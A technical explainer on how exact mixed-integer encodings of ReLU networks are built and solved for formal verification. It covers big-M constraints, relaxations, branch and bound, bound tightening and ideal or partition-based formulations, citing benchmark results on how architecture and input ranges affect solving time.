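# Activation and layer choices that keep exact encodings of neural networks tractable

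## What an exact encoding is and what makes it slow to solve

An exact encoding of a neural network is a list of constraints that an input and an output satisfy together exactly when the trained network maps that input to that output. A solver can use these constraints to either prove that the network has some property on an entire set of inputs, even an infinite one, or find an input that violates the property. Researchers use exact encodings to check image classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and to optimise over a network that stands in for an unknown or complicated function. Some queries finish in a fraction of a second, while others on networks of the same size don't finish within any reasonable time limit. Much of the difference comes from how people design and train the network.

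### The network and the question

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, which is called the pre-activation. Most verification work concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(x, 0). The weighted sums are easy for a solver because they are linear, and the difficulty comes from the ReLU's change in slope at zero.

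A verification question is whether a property of a network's output holds for every input in a given set. The usual case is robustness to small pixel changes. For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels a 784-pixel image from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits as a 7. If each pixel can change independently by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible images form a box, and the question is whether the classifier labels every image in the box as a 7. An image in the box that gets another label is an adversarial example. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts such questions into a standard form by appending a final layer that computes the margin, which in this example is the score for 7 minus the score for a rival digit. The question is then whether the minimum margin over the box is positive.

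*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier checks a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce, so it proves some true properties and leaves others undecided.

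Incomplete verifiers can prove much less robustness than a network has. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed the smallest pixel change that fools several small MNIST networks and compared it with the lower limits that incomplete verifiers could prove. When changes were measured by their largest effect on any one pixel, the best proved limit was less than half the true value. The paper also points out that a time limit makes a complete verifier incomplete, though a longer limit lets it resolve more cases. A faster verifier therefore resolves more cases within the same limit.

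Even an exact encoding describes a network in real-number arithmetic, while computers run the network with rounding. The order of additions can therefore change which side of a property's boundary a very close point falls on. For this reason, the organisers of the annual verification competition re-ran each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

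### Encoding one ReLU

Suppose a verifier already has proved bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on a neuron's pre-activation x, for instance by pushing the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. Let y be the neuron's output and let a be a binary variable, one that may only be 0 or 1. The standard encoding, known as big-M, consists of four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 gives the flat piece of the ReLU. The third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes 0 ≤ x − l, which the bounds already guarantee.

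When a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with the second forces y = x, the sloping piece. The first then requires x ≥ 0, and the third becomes x ≤ u, which the bounds again guarantee. Conversely, every x between l and u has a value of a that satisfies all four constraints, so the encoding allows exactly the input-output pairs the neuron can produce. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives this equivalence as a theorem. Writing these constraints for every ReLU, and the weighted sums as equations, produces a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers.

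Many neurons do not need the binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the pre-activation is never negative on the input set, so y = x and the neuron is a linear equation. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero. Neurons of either kind are called stable. Only an unstable neuron, one with l < 0 < u, requires the solver to make a yes-or-no decision. Stability depends on the input set as well as the weights, since a smaller box of inputs gives narrower bounds and so more stable neurons.

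Tjeng and colleagues found that this distinction explains much more of the solving time than network size does. The table gives their averages per test image for five MNIST classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 0.1.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival digits ruled out early | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
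| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Two hidden layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer of 500, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.4 |

Adversarial training trains the network on images altered to fool it, while certified training minimises a proved upper limit on the worst-case error. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, yet one takes almost forty times as long to verify. The slowest network in the table has about a hundredth as many ReLUs as the largest. The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain the differences in solving time, because the verifier could also rule out more rival digits in advance on the faster networks, and five networks are too few to separate the two effects.

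### The relaxation triangle

A solver cannot afford to try every combination of binary values, so it starts from an easier problem in which each a may take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, or LP, which solvers handle efficiently. What this LP relaxation permits for a single neuron is easy to work out. Take l = −1 and u = 3. The last two constraints become y ≤ 3a and y ≤ x + 1 − a. The first gives a ≥ y/3, and putting that into the second gives y ≤ x + 1 − y/3, or

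y ≤ 0.75·(x + 1).

This is the straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges, and the rest of the triangle is error that the relaxation introduces.

```
y
3.00                                  #
                                  ##
2.25                          ###
                          ####
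1.50                  #####
                  ######
0.75          #######
          ########
0.00  #########
x    -1       0       1       2       3
```

The error is greatest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75, reached at a = 0.25. In general, the maximum error is −lu/(u − l). The relaxation's triangle has area −lu/2, here 1.5, because its bottom edge has length 1 and its opposite corner is 3 above that edge. Doubling both bounds doubles the maximum error and quadruples the area. The error also depends on where the interval lies, since bounds of −2 and 2 have the same width of 4 but give a maximum error of 1, while −0.1 and 3.9 give just under 0.1. An almost stable neuron adds almost no error to the relaxation, although it still needs a binary variable.

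The choice of constants in the encoding therefore matters. Several early encodings used a single constant M, the larger of −l and u, in place of both. For the neuron above, M is 3, which doubles the height at zero to 1.5. When Tjeng and colleagues did this in their own verifier, the mean solving time on one MNIST classifier rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and the mean number of subproblems in the search rose from about 2 to 1,279. Part of the slowdown is indirect, since a looser relaxation of one neuron also loosens the bounds on later layers.

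For a single neuron in isolation, the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU between l and u. Specialists also call it the Planet relaxation, after a verifier by Ehlers. In a network, however, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of quantities that other neurons share, and the triangle does not account for this sharing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes a tighter formulation that models the on and off cases of a neuron with separate copies of its inputs. This adds variables and constraints to every neuron in proportion to its number of inputs, and the relaxation of the full network can still mix on/off patterns that no real input produces.

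### Branch and bound

The search that turns a loose relaxation into a definite answer is branch and bound. A tiny network is enough to show all of it. The one below changes a single sign in a teaching example from Bunel and colleagues. It has two inputs p and q, each between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = max(p + q, 0)
- h₂ = max(p − q, 0)
- z = −h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is z > −5. Both pre-activations range from −4 to 4, so both neurons are unstable, and the top edge of each triangle gives the constraint h ≤ (x + 4)/2.

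The solver first bounds the whole problem. Adding the two top edges gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ p + 4, which is at most 6, so the relaxation proves only that z ≥ −6, which is not enough to settle the matter. The LP attains −6 at p = 2, q = 0, for example, by setting both hidden outputs to 3. In the real network, both hidden outputs are 2 for that input, so z = −4. This is not a counterexample, but it shows that the true minimum lies between −6 and −4.

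The solver then splits on the first neuron. If h₁ is off, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 4, so z ≥ −4. That bound is above −5, so the solver discards the case. If h₁ is on, then h₁ equals p + q exactly, but h₂ is still relaxed and the bound is again −6, at p = q = 2, so the solver splits this case on h₂. If h₂ is on, h₁ + h₂ = 2p, which is at most 4. If h₂ is off, the sum is p + q, which is also at most 4. Both cases give z ≥ −4, so the solver has proved the property after bounding five problems. If the property had been z > −3, the trial run at p = 2, q = 0 would have refuted it before any split.

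In the original example the second pre-activation is −p − q. Its bounds and triangle are the same, but the two top edges add up to exactly 4, so the relaxation proves z ≥ −4 without a search. Two networks with the same number of unstable neurons and identical triangles can therefore differ in whether they need a search, because this depends on how the neurons' errors combine as well as how large they are.

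With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. The small convolutional network with 121 unstable neurons has more than 10³⁶ conceivable patterns per image, yet its average solving time was 3.5 seconds. Solving time depends mainly on how early the solver can discard cases, which depends on the bounds.

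A verifier may also split the input set instead of a neuron, say into p ≤ 0 and p ≥ 0. Bunel and colleagues found this highly effective on small problems with few inputs, because smaller input ranges tighten the bounds of every layer. It works poorly on image networks, where choosing well among hundreds of pixels takes more computation as their number grows, and where splitting only on inputs leaves out thousands of neurons that the verifier could split instead.

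### General solvers and specialised verifiers

A commercial MILP solver such as Gurobi can run the search on the encoding, solving a linear program at every node, or subproblem. This is still the natural choice when the network is part of a larger optimisation problem with its own variables and constraints. For checking a network on its own, the leading tools now use methods that need less computation.

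Bound propagation, the method they use, does not need the LP. It replaces each unstable ReLU with one line above and one line below, so that linear bounds can pass through the layers. The upper line is the top of the triangle. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the lower bound as y ≥ αx, for any α between 0 and 1. For the neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the region between the lines has area 6 − 4α. The area falls from 6 at α = 0 to 2 at α = 1, compared with 1.5 for the triangle. Choosing the smallest area for each neuron does not guarantee the best bound on the output, so verifiers tune the slopes of all neurons together by gradient ascent.

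A single bound of this kind is weaker than the LP bound, but it takes about as much computation as one pass through the network, and a graphics processor can compute bounds for many subproblems at once. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that splitting a neuron, which fixes it as on or off, may not improve the propagated bounds at all, because plain propagation cannot carry the new constraint (p + q ≥ 0 in the example above) to the other neurons. β-CROWN solves this by attaching a penalty multiplier to each split and optimising the multipliers along with the slopes.

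This design now dominates. At VNN-COMP 2026 the winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on these techniques, which settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. It does not abandon MILP: on smaller networks it passes a MILP encoding to a solver, with bounds from propagation as the constants. The competition also gives a rough idea of what the search adds. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately stopped after an attack and an incomplete bound, with no branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. (It ran without a graphics processor and scored on fewer benchmarks, so branching does not account for the whole difference.)

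A verifier can win a competition and still scale poorly. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, argue that the competition had favoured instances a good tool can solve within tens of seconds. They ran α,β-CROWN on an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs that was not trained to be easy to verify. It verified 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds per image and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds, which still left half of all images undecided. On a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained for easy verification but only 29% accurate, it left no image undecided and took 2 seconds on average. Extra time helps so little on the smaller network because the number of cases a verifier can process grows linearly with time, while the number it must process grows exponentially with the number of splits required.

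On the 500-ReLU network, a full MILP encoding verified 40% of the images, the same share as α,β-CROWN, but took about 6,100 seconds per image compared with 1,026. Liao and colleagues decided more images by combining the two approaches. They ran α,β-CROWN briefly, then solved many small MILPs that keep binary variables for a few important neurons and relax the rest. Across their six hard networks, this left 8–15% of images undecided, compared with 20–58% for α,β-CROWN alone. The choice between the two kinds of solver is therefore less settled than the competition ranking suggests, at least for networks that were not trained to be easy to verify.

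### What a designer can influence

Solving time is roughly the number of nodes in the search multiplied by the time spent on each. A designer can influence solving time through the number of unstable neurons, the tightness of each neuron's relaxation, and the time needed to solve one node.

The number of unstable neurons determines how many decisions the solver has to make. The clearest evidence that this number matters in its own right comes from Relusplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark by Li and Nguyen. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function the network computes stays the same. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify.

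A tighter LP relaxation lets the solver discard cases sooner, but the relaxation can become tighter without reducing the number of decisions the solver faces. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trained small networks to imitate standard test functions and then used Gurobi to find the networks' minima. A training penalty on the looseness of the relaxation nearly closed the gap between the relaxed and true outputs, but it did not reduce the number of unstable neurons, which Gurobi still had to branch on. A penalty on the width of the pre-activation bounds reduced both the gap and the number of unstable neurons. On two of the simpler functions, it cut the unstable neurons in a network with three hidden layers from 75 to between 32 and 43, and Gurobi then solved most networks in under a second. Without any penalty, the networks with five hidden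 layers exceeded the 1,800-second limit.

The time needed to process each search node grows with the size of the whole network, including stable neurons, since every layer adds variables to the LP or work to the propagation. Bunel and colleagues name LP solving as a bottleneck for larger networks. They also found a trade-off between the tightness of the relaxation and the time spent per node. Recomputing the bounds of every layer after each split gives the tightest relaxation, but on some problems updating only some of the layers worked better, even though it made the search larger.

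## Bounded inputs and the tightness of the encoding

Every constant in the big-M encoding comes from the ranges set for the network's inputs, so these ranges affect both how many neurons are unstable and how loose each neuron's relaxation is.

### From input ranges to constants

A ReLU has no exact mixed-integer linear encoding unless its input range is finite. If the pre-activation x could be any real number, no finite l or u would be valid in the constraints y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a). Other linear constraints would fail too. In any system of linear constraints, if the solutions with a = 0 extend to infinity in some direction, the solutions with a = 1 must also extend in that direction. The flat piece of the ReLU extends left forever, so a system that allows the point (1, 1) on the sloping piece would also have to allow every point directly to its left. This includes (0, 1), although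 the ReLU of 0 is 0. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, therefore assume a bounded input set throughout. They add that a solver also needs bounds on the variables to prove any useful limit on the optimum.

A robustness question specifies the input ranges, such as 0.1 either side of each pixel's value. When a network stands in for another function, the user must choose the ranges, and the natural choice is the region the training data cover.

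Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the network. Suppose neuron i has weights wᵢⱼ and constant bᵢ, and its input j lies between Lⱼ and Uⱼ. Then its pre-activation bounds are

- lᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ min(wᵢⱼ·Lⱼ, wᵢⱼ·Uⱼ)
- uᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ max(wᵢⱼ·Lⱼ, wᵢⱼ·Uⱼ)

A neuron's pre-activation reaches its upper bound uᵢ when each input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the bottom. The opposite settings give the lower bound lᵢ. The neuron's output then lies between max(lᵢ, 0) and max(uᵢ, 0), which serve as the input range for the next layer. The computation takes a few matrix multiplications per layer.

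In the first layer the bounds are exact when the inputs vary independently, because some point in the box puts every input at the end of its range that the formula requires. In later layers the bounds can be loose, because a neuron's inputs depend on one another. The small network from the branch-and-bound example has p and q between −2 and 2, h₁ = max(p + q, 0) and h₂ = max(p − q, 0). Suppose it also has a second-layer neuron with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 7. Each h lies between 0 and 4, so interval arithmetic gives bounds of −7 and 1 and the neuron looks unstable. But h₁ reaches 4 only at p = q = 2, where h₂ is 0. The sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 4, so the true upper bound is −3 and the neuron is always off. Such errors compound from layer to layer, which is one reason deeper networks are harder to verify.

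### Tightening the bounds

A solver can recover some of the lost dependence by computing each neuron's bounds with two linear programs. One maximises the neuron's pre-activation and the other minimises it, both subject to the relaxed encoding of all earlier layers. In the example, the top edges of the two triangles give h₁ + h₂ ≤ p + 4 ≤ 6. This lowers the new neuron's upper bound from 1 to −1, so the neuron no longer needs a binary variable.

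If the neuron's constant were −5 instead of −7, the linear program would give an upper bound of 1 and leave the neuron unstable, even though its true maximum is −1. Proving that maximum with the big-M encoding requires keeping the binary variables and solving a MILP. This can take exponential time, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solver can stop early and still use the best bound it has proved so far.

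Refining a bound doesn't tighten the encoding once the neuron is stable. In the example with constant −7, the linear program gave an upper bound of −1, while the true value is −3. Closing that gap would have no effect, because the neuron's output is 0 with either bound and its encoding no longer contains l or u. Refinement also has no effect once l ≥ 0. For an unstable neuron, any improvement in l or u lowers the top of the triangle.

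Tjeng and colleagues built their verifier around this observation. For each neuron, it computes an upper bound with interval arithmetic and stops if the bound is at most 0. Otherwise it computes a lower bound and stops if that is at least 0. It uses linear programs only for the neurons that remain unstable.

Limits on a network's output can also tighten the bounds on its earlier neurons by ruling out some of their possible values. A plain robustness check has no such limits, but an optimisation problem that contains networks often does. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, used ten ReLU networks to model the flow of oil and gas through pipes in a production-planning problem. The solver reached a proved optimum with bound tightening, but without it found no feasible plan within the practical time limit.

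### What a narrow input set is worth

In a 2017 experiment, Tjeng and colleagues measured the contribution of each of these ingredients by altering one feature of their verifier at a time. They used a small convolutional MNIST classifier with certified training and allowed pixel changes of up to 0.1. The table gives the mean time per image.

| Change to the verifier | Seconds computing bounds | Seconds searching | Mean nodes | Images timed out |
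|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds that hold for every possible image | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| One constant M in place of −l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

Skipping interval arithmetic doubled the time spent on bounds and left the size of the search unchanged, as the argument about stable neurons predicts.

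For the third row, the verifier computed its bounds as if every pixel could take any value from 0 to 1, and added the limit of 0.1 only afterwards. The same bounds could then be reused for all images, but computing them took 3,593 seconds, which the table leaves out. Even without that time, reuse was slower, with an average total of 58 seconds per image compared with 3.5 seconds for bounds tailored to each image. A pixel that can move by 0.1 has a range of at most 0.2 instead of 1, and a black pixel has a range of only 0.1 because values cannot fall below 0. Tailored first-layer intervals are therefore at least five times narrower, which also tightens the bounds in every later layer.

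The slowdown in the last row came mostly from computing the bounds. Each bounding problem contains the encoding of earlier neurons, so loose constants in that encoding also make it slower to compute tighter ones.

Networks can still differ widely under the same input ranges. Of the two small convolutional networks compared earlier, the one with adversarial training had on average more than four times as many unstable neurons and took almost forty times as long. The median image needed no branching on either network, but one image in a hundred took more than 20,000 nodes on the slower one. On the faster network, 99% of images took at most one node.

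The count of unstable neurons is only a rough guide across different architectures. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. It averaged 1,906 unstable neurons but only 15 seconds per image, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Their fully connected MNIST network with 298 unstable neurons took 312 seconds. On the residual network, bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes before the search, whereas on the MNIST network they ruled out none. (The residual network was also wrong on 73% of test images, so it is hardly a model to copy.)

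### When tighter bounds repay their computation

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, tested bound tightening on a much more varied set of networks. They trained 1,080 networks to imitate three standard test functions of two variables: Peaks, Ackley and Himmelblau. The networks had 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons and used either the ReLU or one of two versions that cap its output. They were trained with six strengths of penalty on the absolute size of the weights, including none. The researchers gave Gurobi 300 seconds to find each network's minimum over the function's whole domain, for example a square with both inputs between −5 and 5. A robustness check, by contrast, covers only inputs close to one known point.

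Linear programs reduced the distance between l and u to 0.54 of what interval arithmetic gave (geometric mean) and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On the problems that Gurobi solved both with and without this tightening, the solving time fell to 0.57 of its former value. But with tightening, Gurobi solved only one more problem within the limit, 912 compared with 911.

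Narrower bounds do not always tighten the relaxation. In another part of the study, Plate and colleagues multiplied each neuron's incoming weights and constant by some positive number c and divided its outgoing weights by c, choosing c to make the weights small overall. The network still computes the same function. On the 360 networks with uncapped ReLUs, this cut the average distance between the bounds to 0.39 of its former value but reduced solving time only to 0.94. The neuron's l, u and output y all scale by c, so its triangle keeps its shape, and the next layer receives the same values as before. The relaxation therefore changes only in its units, and no neuron becomes stable. The small gain in solving time must come from rounding or from the choices the solver happens to make.

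Rescaling followed by tightening reduced the time ratio to 0.47, compared with 0.57 for tightening alone. The comparison is not fair because the second figure also includes networks with capped activations, whose bounds are already fairly narrow, so tightening has less room to improve them.

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) report that whether still tighter bounds are worth computing depends on the network's depth. They trained fully connected MNIST networks of four shapes and compared three kinds of bound. The quickest to compute is a single limit for an entire layer, which is even looser than interval arithmetic. The next comes from linear programs, and the slowest from MILPs with up to an hour for each bound. The bounds from linear programs were usually close to those from MILPs, but were twice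 as large in the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons.

Badilla and colleagues then used each set of bounds to search for adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 0.18. On the shallower networks, even the bounds that were quickest to compute let Gurobi get within 1% of the optimum, so tighter bounds could add little. On a network with two hidden layers of 800, bounds from linear programs did better than the tighter ones from MILPs. On the deepest networks, the MILP bounds gave the best results. The paper recommends linear programs as a general rule and suggests a mixture, with quickly computed bounds in the first layers and MILPs only in the deep ones. It used ten images for each configuration, so the linear programs' advantage on the network with two layers of 800 may be chance. The comparison also leaves out the time spent computing the bounds, which favours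 the slower methods.

In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) computed bounds in five ways for fully connected MNIST networks from the verification competition, with 256 ReLUs per layer, and ran Gurobi on the resulting MILPs. Each of the 85 problems had a 20-minute limit, which included the time spent computing bounds.

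| Source of the bounds | Unstable neurons | Mean width of bounds | Seconds computing bounds | Seconds solving | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 4 | 709 | 37 |
| Bound propagation | 302 | 96 | 4 | 346 | 62 |
| Bound propagation with tuned slopes | 269 | 54 | 5 | 341 | 61 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 102 | 13 | 121 | 81 | 79 |
| MILPs over a few earlier layers | 102 | 12 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

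The last row is the paper's own method. To bound a neuron, it encodes only the preceding two to five layers and uses the bounds already computed at the start of that window as fixed input ranges. These smaller MILPs finish sooner, and each has a 30-second limit. The method also stops a MILP as soon as the pre-activation's sign is determined.

Bound propagation is worth using, since it solved 25 more problems than interval arithmetic and took no longer. Whether MILPs are worth using depends more on the computing power and time available. Zhao and colleagues ran them on 512 processor threads at once, so a 90-second run could use up to 13 hours of single-thread computing. With a short time limit, the quick methods solved more problems.

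These results look very different from those of Plate and colleagues, who gained a single extra problem. Zhao and colleagues used a stronger form of tightening, and their inputs stayed near a given image, where many neurons are stable and a good enough bound can prove it. Their MILPs removed more than 80% of the unstable neurons that remained after interval arithmetic. When the inputs range over a function's entire domain, many neurons switch on and off within it, so no bound can prove them stable.

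### Exact bounds and a loose encoding

Even perfect bounds do not make the big-M encoding tight. Anderson and colleagues show this with a single neuron whose pre-activation is x = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its exact bounds are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the pre-activation is −0.5, so the true output is 0. With a = 0.5, however, the two upper constraints become

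- y ≤ 0.5·0.5 = 0.25
- y ≤ −0.5 + 1.5·(1 − 0.5) = 0.25

and the relaxation allows y = 0.25.

The tightest possible relaxation contains only averages of input-output pairs that the neuron can produce. A corner of the square is not an average of other points in the square, so this relaxation allows only the true output there. The big-M constraints are looser because they depend on the inputs only through their sum. For example, the pre-activation is −1.5 at (0, 0) and 0.5 at (1, 1), and the outputs at those points average 0.25. That average belongs at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), where the pre-activation is −0.5. The constraints allow it at every point with x₁ + x₂ = 1, including the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the true output is 0.

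The triangle in the previous section is therefore the best relaxation only for a neuron with one input, or when the neuron's inputs are ignored. Its error can grow with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up n inputs, with n even, each between −γ and γ. At the corner where the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, the sum and the true output are both 0. But the bounds on the sum are −γn and γn, so the triangle allows any output up to γn/2 there. With 784 inputs and γ = 0.1, that is 39.2.

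### Ideal and partition-based formulations

One remedy is to give each neuron separate copies of its inputs for the on and off cases. This gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron, but the number of variables grows quickly. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the hidden layers of an MNIST network with two layers of 200 ReLUs would need about 198,000 continuous variables, compared with 1,184 for big-M.

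Their main result is a formulation that is just as tight without any extra variables. It is ideal, which means that at every corner of the LP relaxation the binary variable is already 0 or 1. For each input i, let sᵢ and tᵢ be the smallest and largest values that wᵢ·xᵢ can take. The formulation keeps the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x and adds one upper constraint for every subset S of the inputs:

y ≤ b·a + Σ (wᵢ·xᵢ − sᵢ·(1 − a)) + Σ tᵢ·a

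The first sum runs over the inputs in S and the second over the rest. If S contains every input, the constraint reduces to y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), and if S is empty it reduces to y ≤ u·a. The two upper constraints of big-M therefore belong to a family of 2ⁿ constraints.

For the neuron on the unit square, taking S = {2} gives y ≤ x₂ − 0.5·a. Since y ≤ 0.5·a, this implies y ≤ x₂ − y, or y ≤ 0.5·x₂. At the corner where x₂ = 0, this allows only y = 0.

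No solver could hold all 2ⁿ constraints for a neuron with hundreds of inputs, but it can add them as needed. After solving the relaxation, it finds the constraint that the current solution violates most, adds it, and solves again. Each input contributes separately to the constraint, so the work of finding it grows only linearly with the number of inputs. For each i, the solver compares wᵢ·xᵢ − sᵢ·(1 − a) with tᵢ·a and puts i in S if the former is smaller. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a = 0.5, the comparison is 1 against 0.5 for the first input and 0 against 0.5 for the second, so S = {2}. The constraint's right-hand side is then −0.75 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.25, which rules out the solution with y = 0.25.

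The extra constraints can make branching unnecessary. In the branch-and-bound example, the solver had to bound five problems to prove that z = −h₁ − h₂ stays above −5. Taking S = {q} for each hidden neuron gives h₁ ≤ q + 2 and h₂ ≤ 2 − q. Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4, so the first relaxation proves z ≥ −4. The same two constraints would show that the second-layer neuron with constant −5 is always off, which the big-M linear program could not show. But as with the copied inputs, the tightness guarantee covers only one neuron at a time.

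Anderson and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, using 100 images, pixel changes of up to 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes. With the plain big-M encoding Gurobi failed to finish on 79 images, and its average time was 1,233 seconds. Adding violated constraints during the search brought the average down to 174 seconds. The version with copied inputs averaged 890 seconds. They then trained the same architecture with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which raised the share of neurons that were provably stable from 28% to 73%. Plain big-M now averaged 435 seconds and the version with added constraints 9 seconds, while the version with copied inputs took even longer than before, at 1,120 seconds. A tight formulation and a network with many stable neurons thus reinforce each other, provided the formulation stays small. (These are shifted geometric means, and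 they count an unfinished run as 30 minutes, so the advantage over big-M on the first network is probably larger than it looks.)

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) offer a compromise between the big-M and ideal formulations. They divide a neuron's inputs into N groups, replace each group by its weighted sum, and apply the ideal formulation to the N sums as if they were the inputs. The result is equivalent to big-M when there is one group, and it is the ideal formulation when each input has its own group. Merging any two groups makes the relaxation strictly looser. A neuron with 100 inputs in two groups needs either two extra variables or four upper constraints, instead of the 2¹⁰⁰ upper constraints in the ideal formulation.

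The choice of groups matters as well as their number. Suppose four inputs between 0 and 1 have weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If a group combines a weight of 1 with a weight of 100, its sum depends almost entirely on the second input, and the bounds on the sum barely constrain the first. Tsay and colleagues therefore group inputs with similar weights, which worked better than random grouping in their tests. With bound tightening, poorly chosen groups did worse than plain big-M.

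The partition-based formulations usually needed only a few groups. In one set of tests, Gurobi ran 100 robustness checks on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with pixel changes of up to 0.01 and a limit of one hour per check. It finished 40 with big-M, 72 with two groups and 35 with four. In another set, the task was to find the most damaging change to an image for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Four groups did best on this task, solving 85 problems, compared with 69 for two groups and 62 for big-M. More groups shrink the search tree but make every node slower to process, and performance on the fully connected network declined again from about seven groups. Across all the experiments, the partition-based formulations solved 25% more problems than big-M and were about twice as fast on the problems that both solved.

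### What this means for the inputs

The number of inputs affects the encoding from the first layer onwards. If every input can move by ε in either direction, the interval between a first-layer neuron's bounds has width 2ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Adding inputs widens this interval unless training makes the weights smaller. If the typical weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, as in common initialization schemes, the interval still widens in proportion to √n. Removing an unneeded input, or fixing it at a known value, removes its term from the sum.

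Normalising the inputs does not by itself tighten the encoding. Subtracting a mean from an input and dividing by a scale s divides the input's range by s, but a network that computes the same function has a weight s times as large on that input, so the product that enters the bounds is unchanged. The ranges do need converting to normalised units. With s = 0.3, a pixel change of 0.1 becomes 0.33, and a verifier that keeps using 0.1 checks a smaller change than intended. Normalisation can still matter indirectly, because it affects how training distributes the weights and how numerically stable the solver is. A narrower range in the original units reliably tightens the encoding. If a temperature only varies between 20 and 80 degrees in operation, a range of 0 to 500 adds solving time for no benefit.

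Reducing the number of inputs per neuron also helps. Tjeng and colleagues took the fully connected MNIST network that had averaged 312 seconds per image and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The average time fell to 70 seconds and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They had scaled up the remaining weights to keep the total absolute weight of each layer the same, so narrower first-layer intervals are unlikely to explain much of the gain. They attribute it to a smaller encoding and to the removal of tiny coefficients, which avoids numerical problems. Removing 90% of the first-layer weights cut the time to 22 seconds, but it raised the test error to 4.93% and made the network easier to fool. Each input removed from a neuron also halves the number of its ideal constraints.

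When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges. Halving every range halves the width of every first-layer interval, and any neuron whose interval no longer contains zero becomes stable. In the small example, dividing the square at p = 0 and recomputing the bounds improves the proved limit on z from −6 to −2.67 in the left half and −5.33 in the right half. Splitting on the first neuron gave −4 and −6, so the limit did not improve in one of the two cases.

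Halving every input's range quickly produces too many boxes: 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. A verifier can split only some of the inputs, but each pixel in an image usually has a small effect on any neuron, so a single split tightens the bounds very little. This helps explain the poor results on images that Bunel and colleagues reported.

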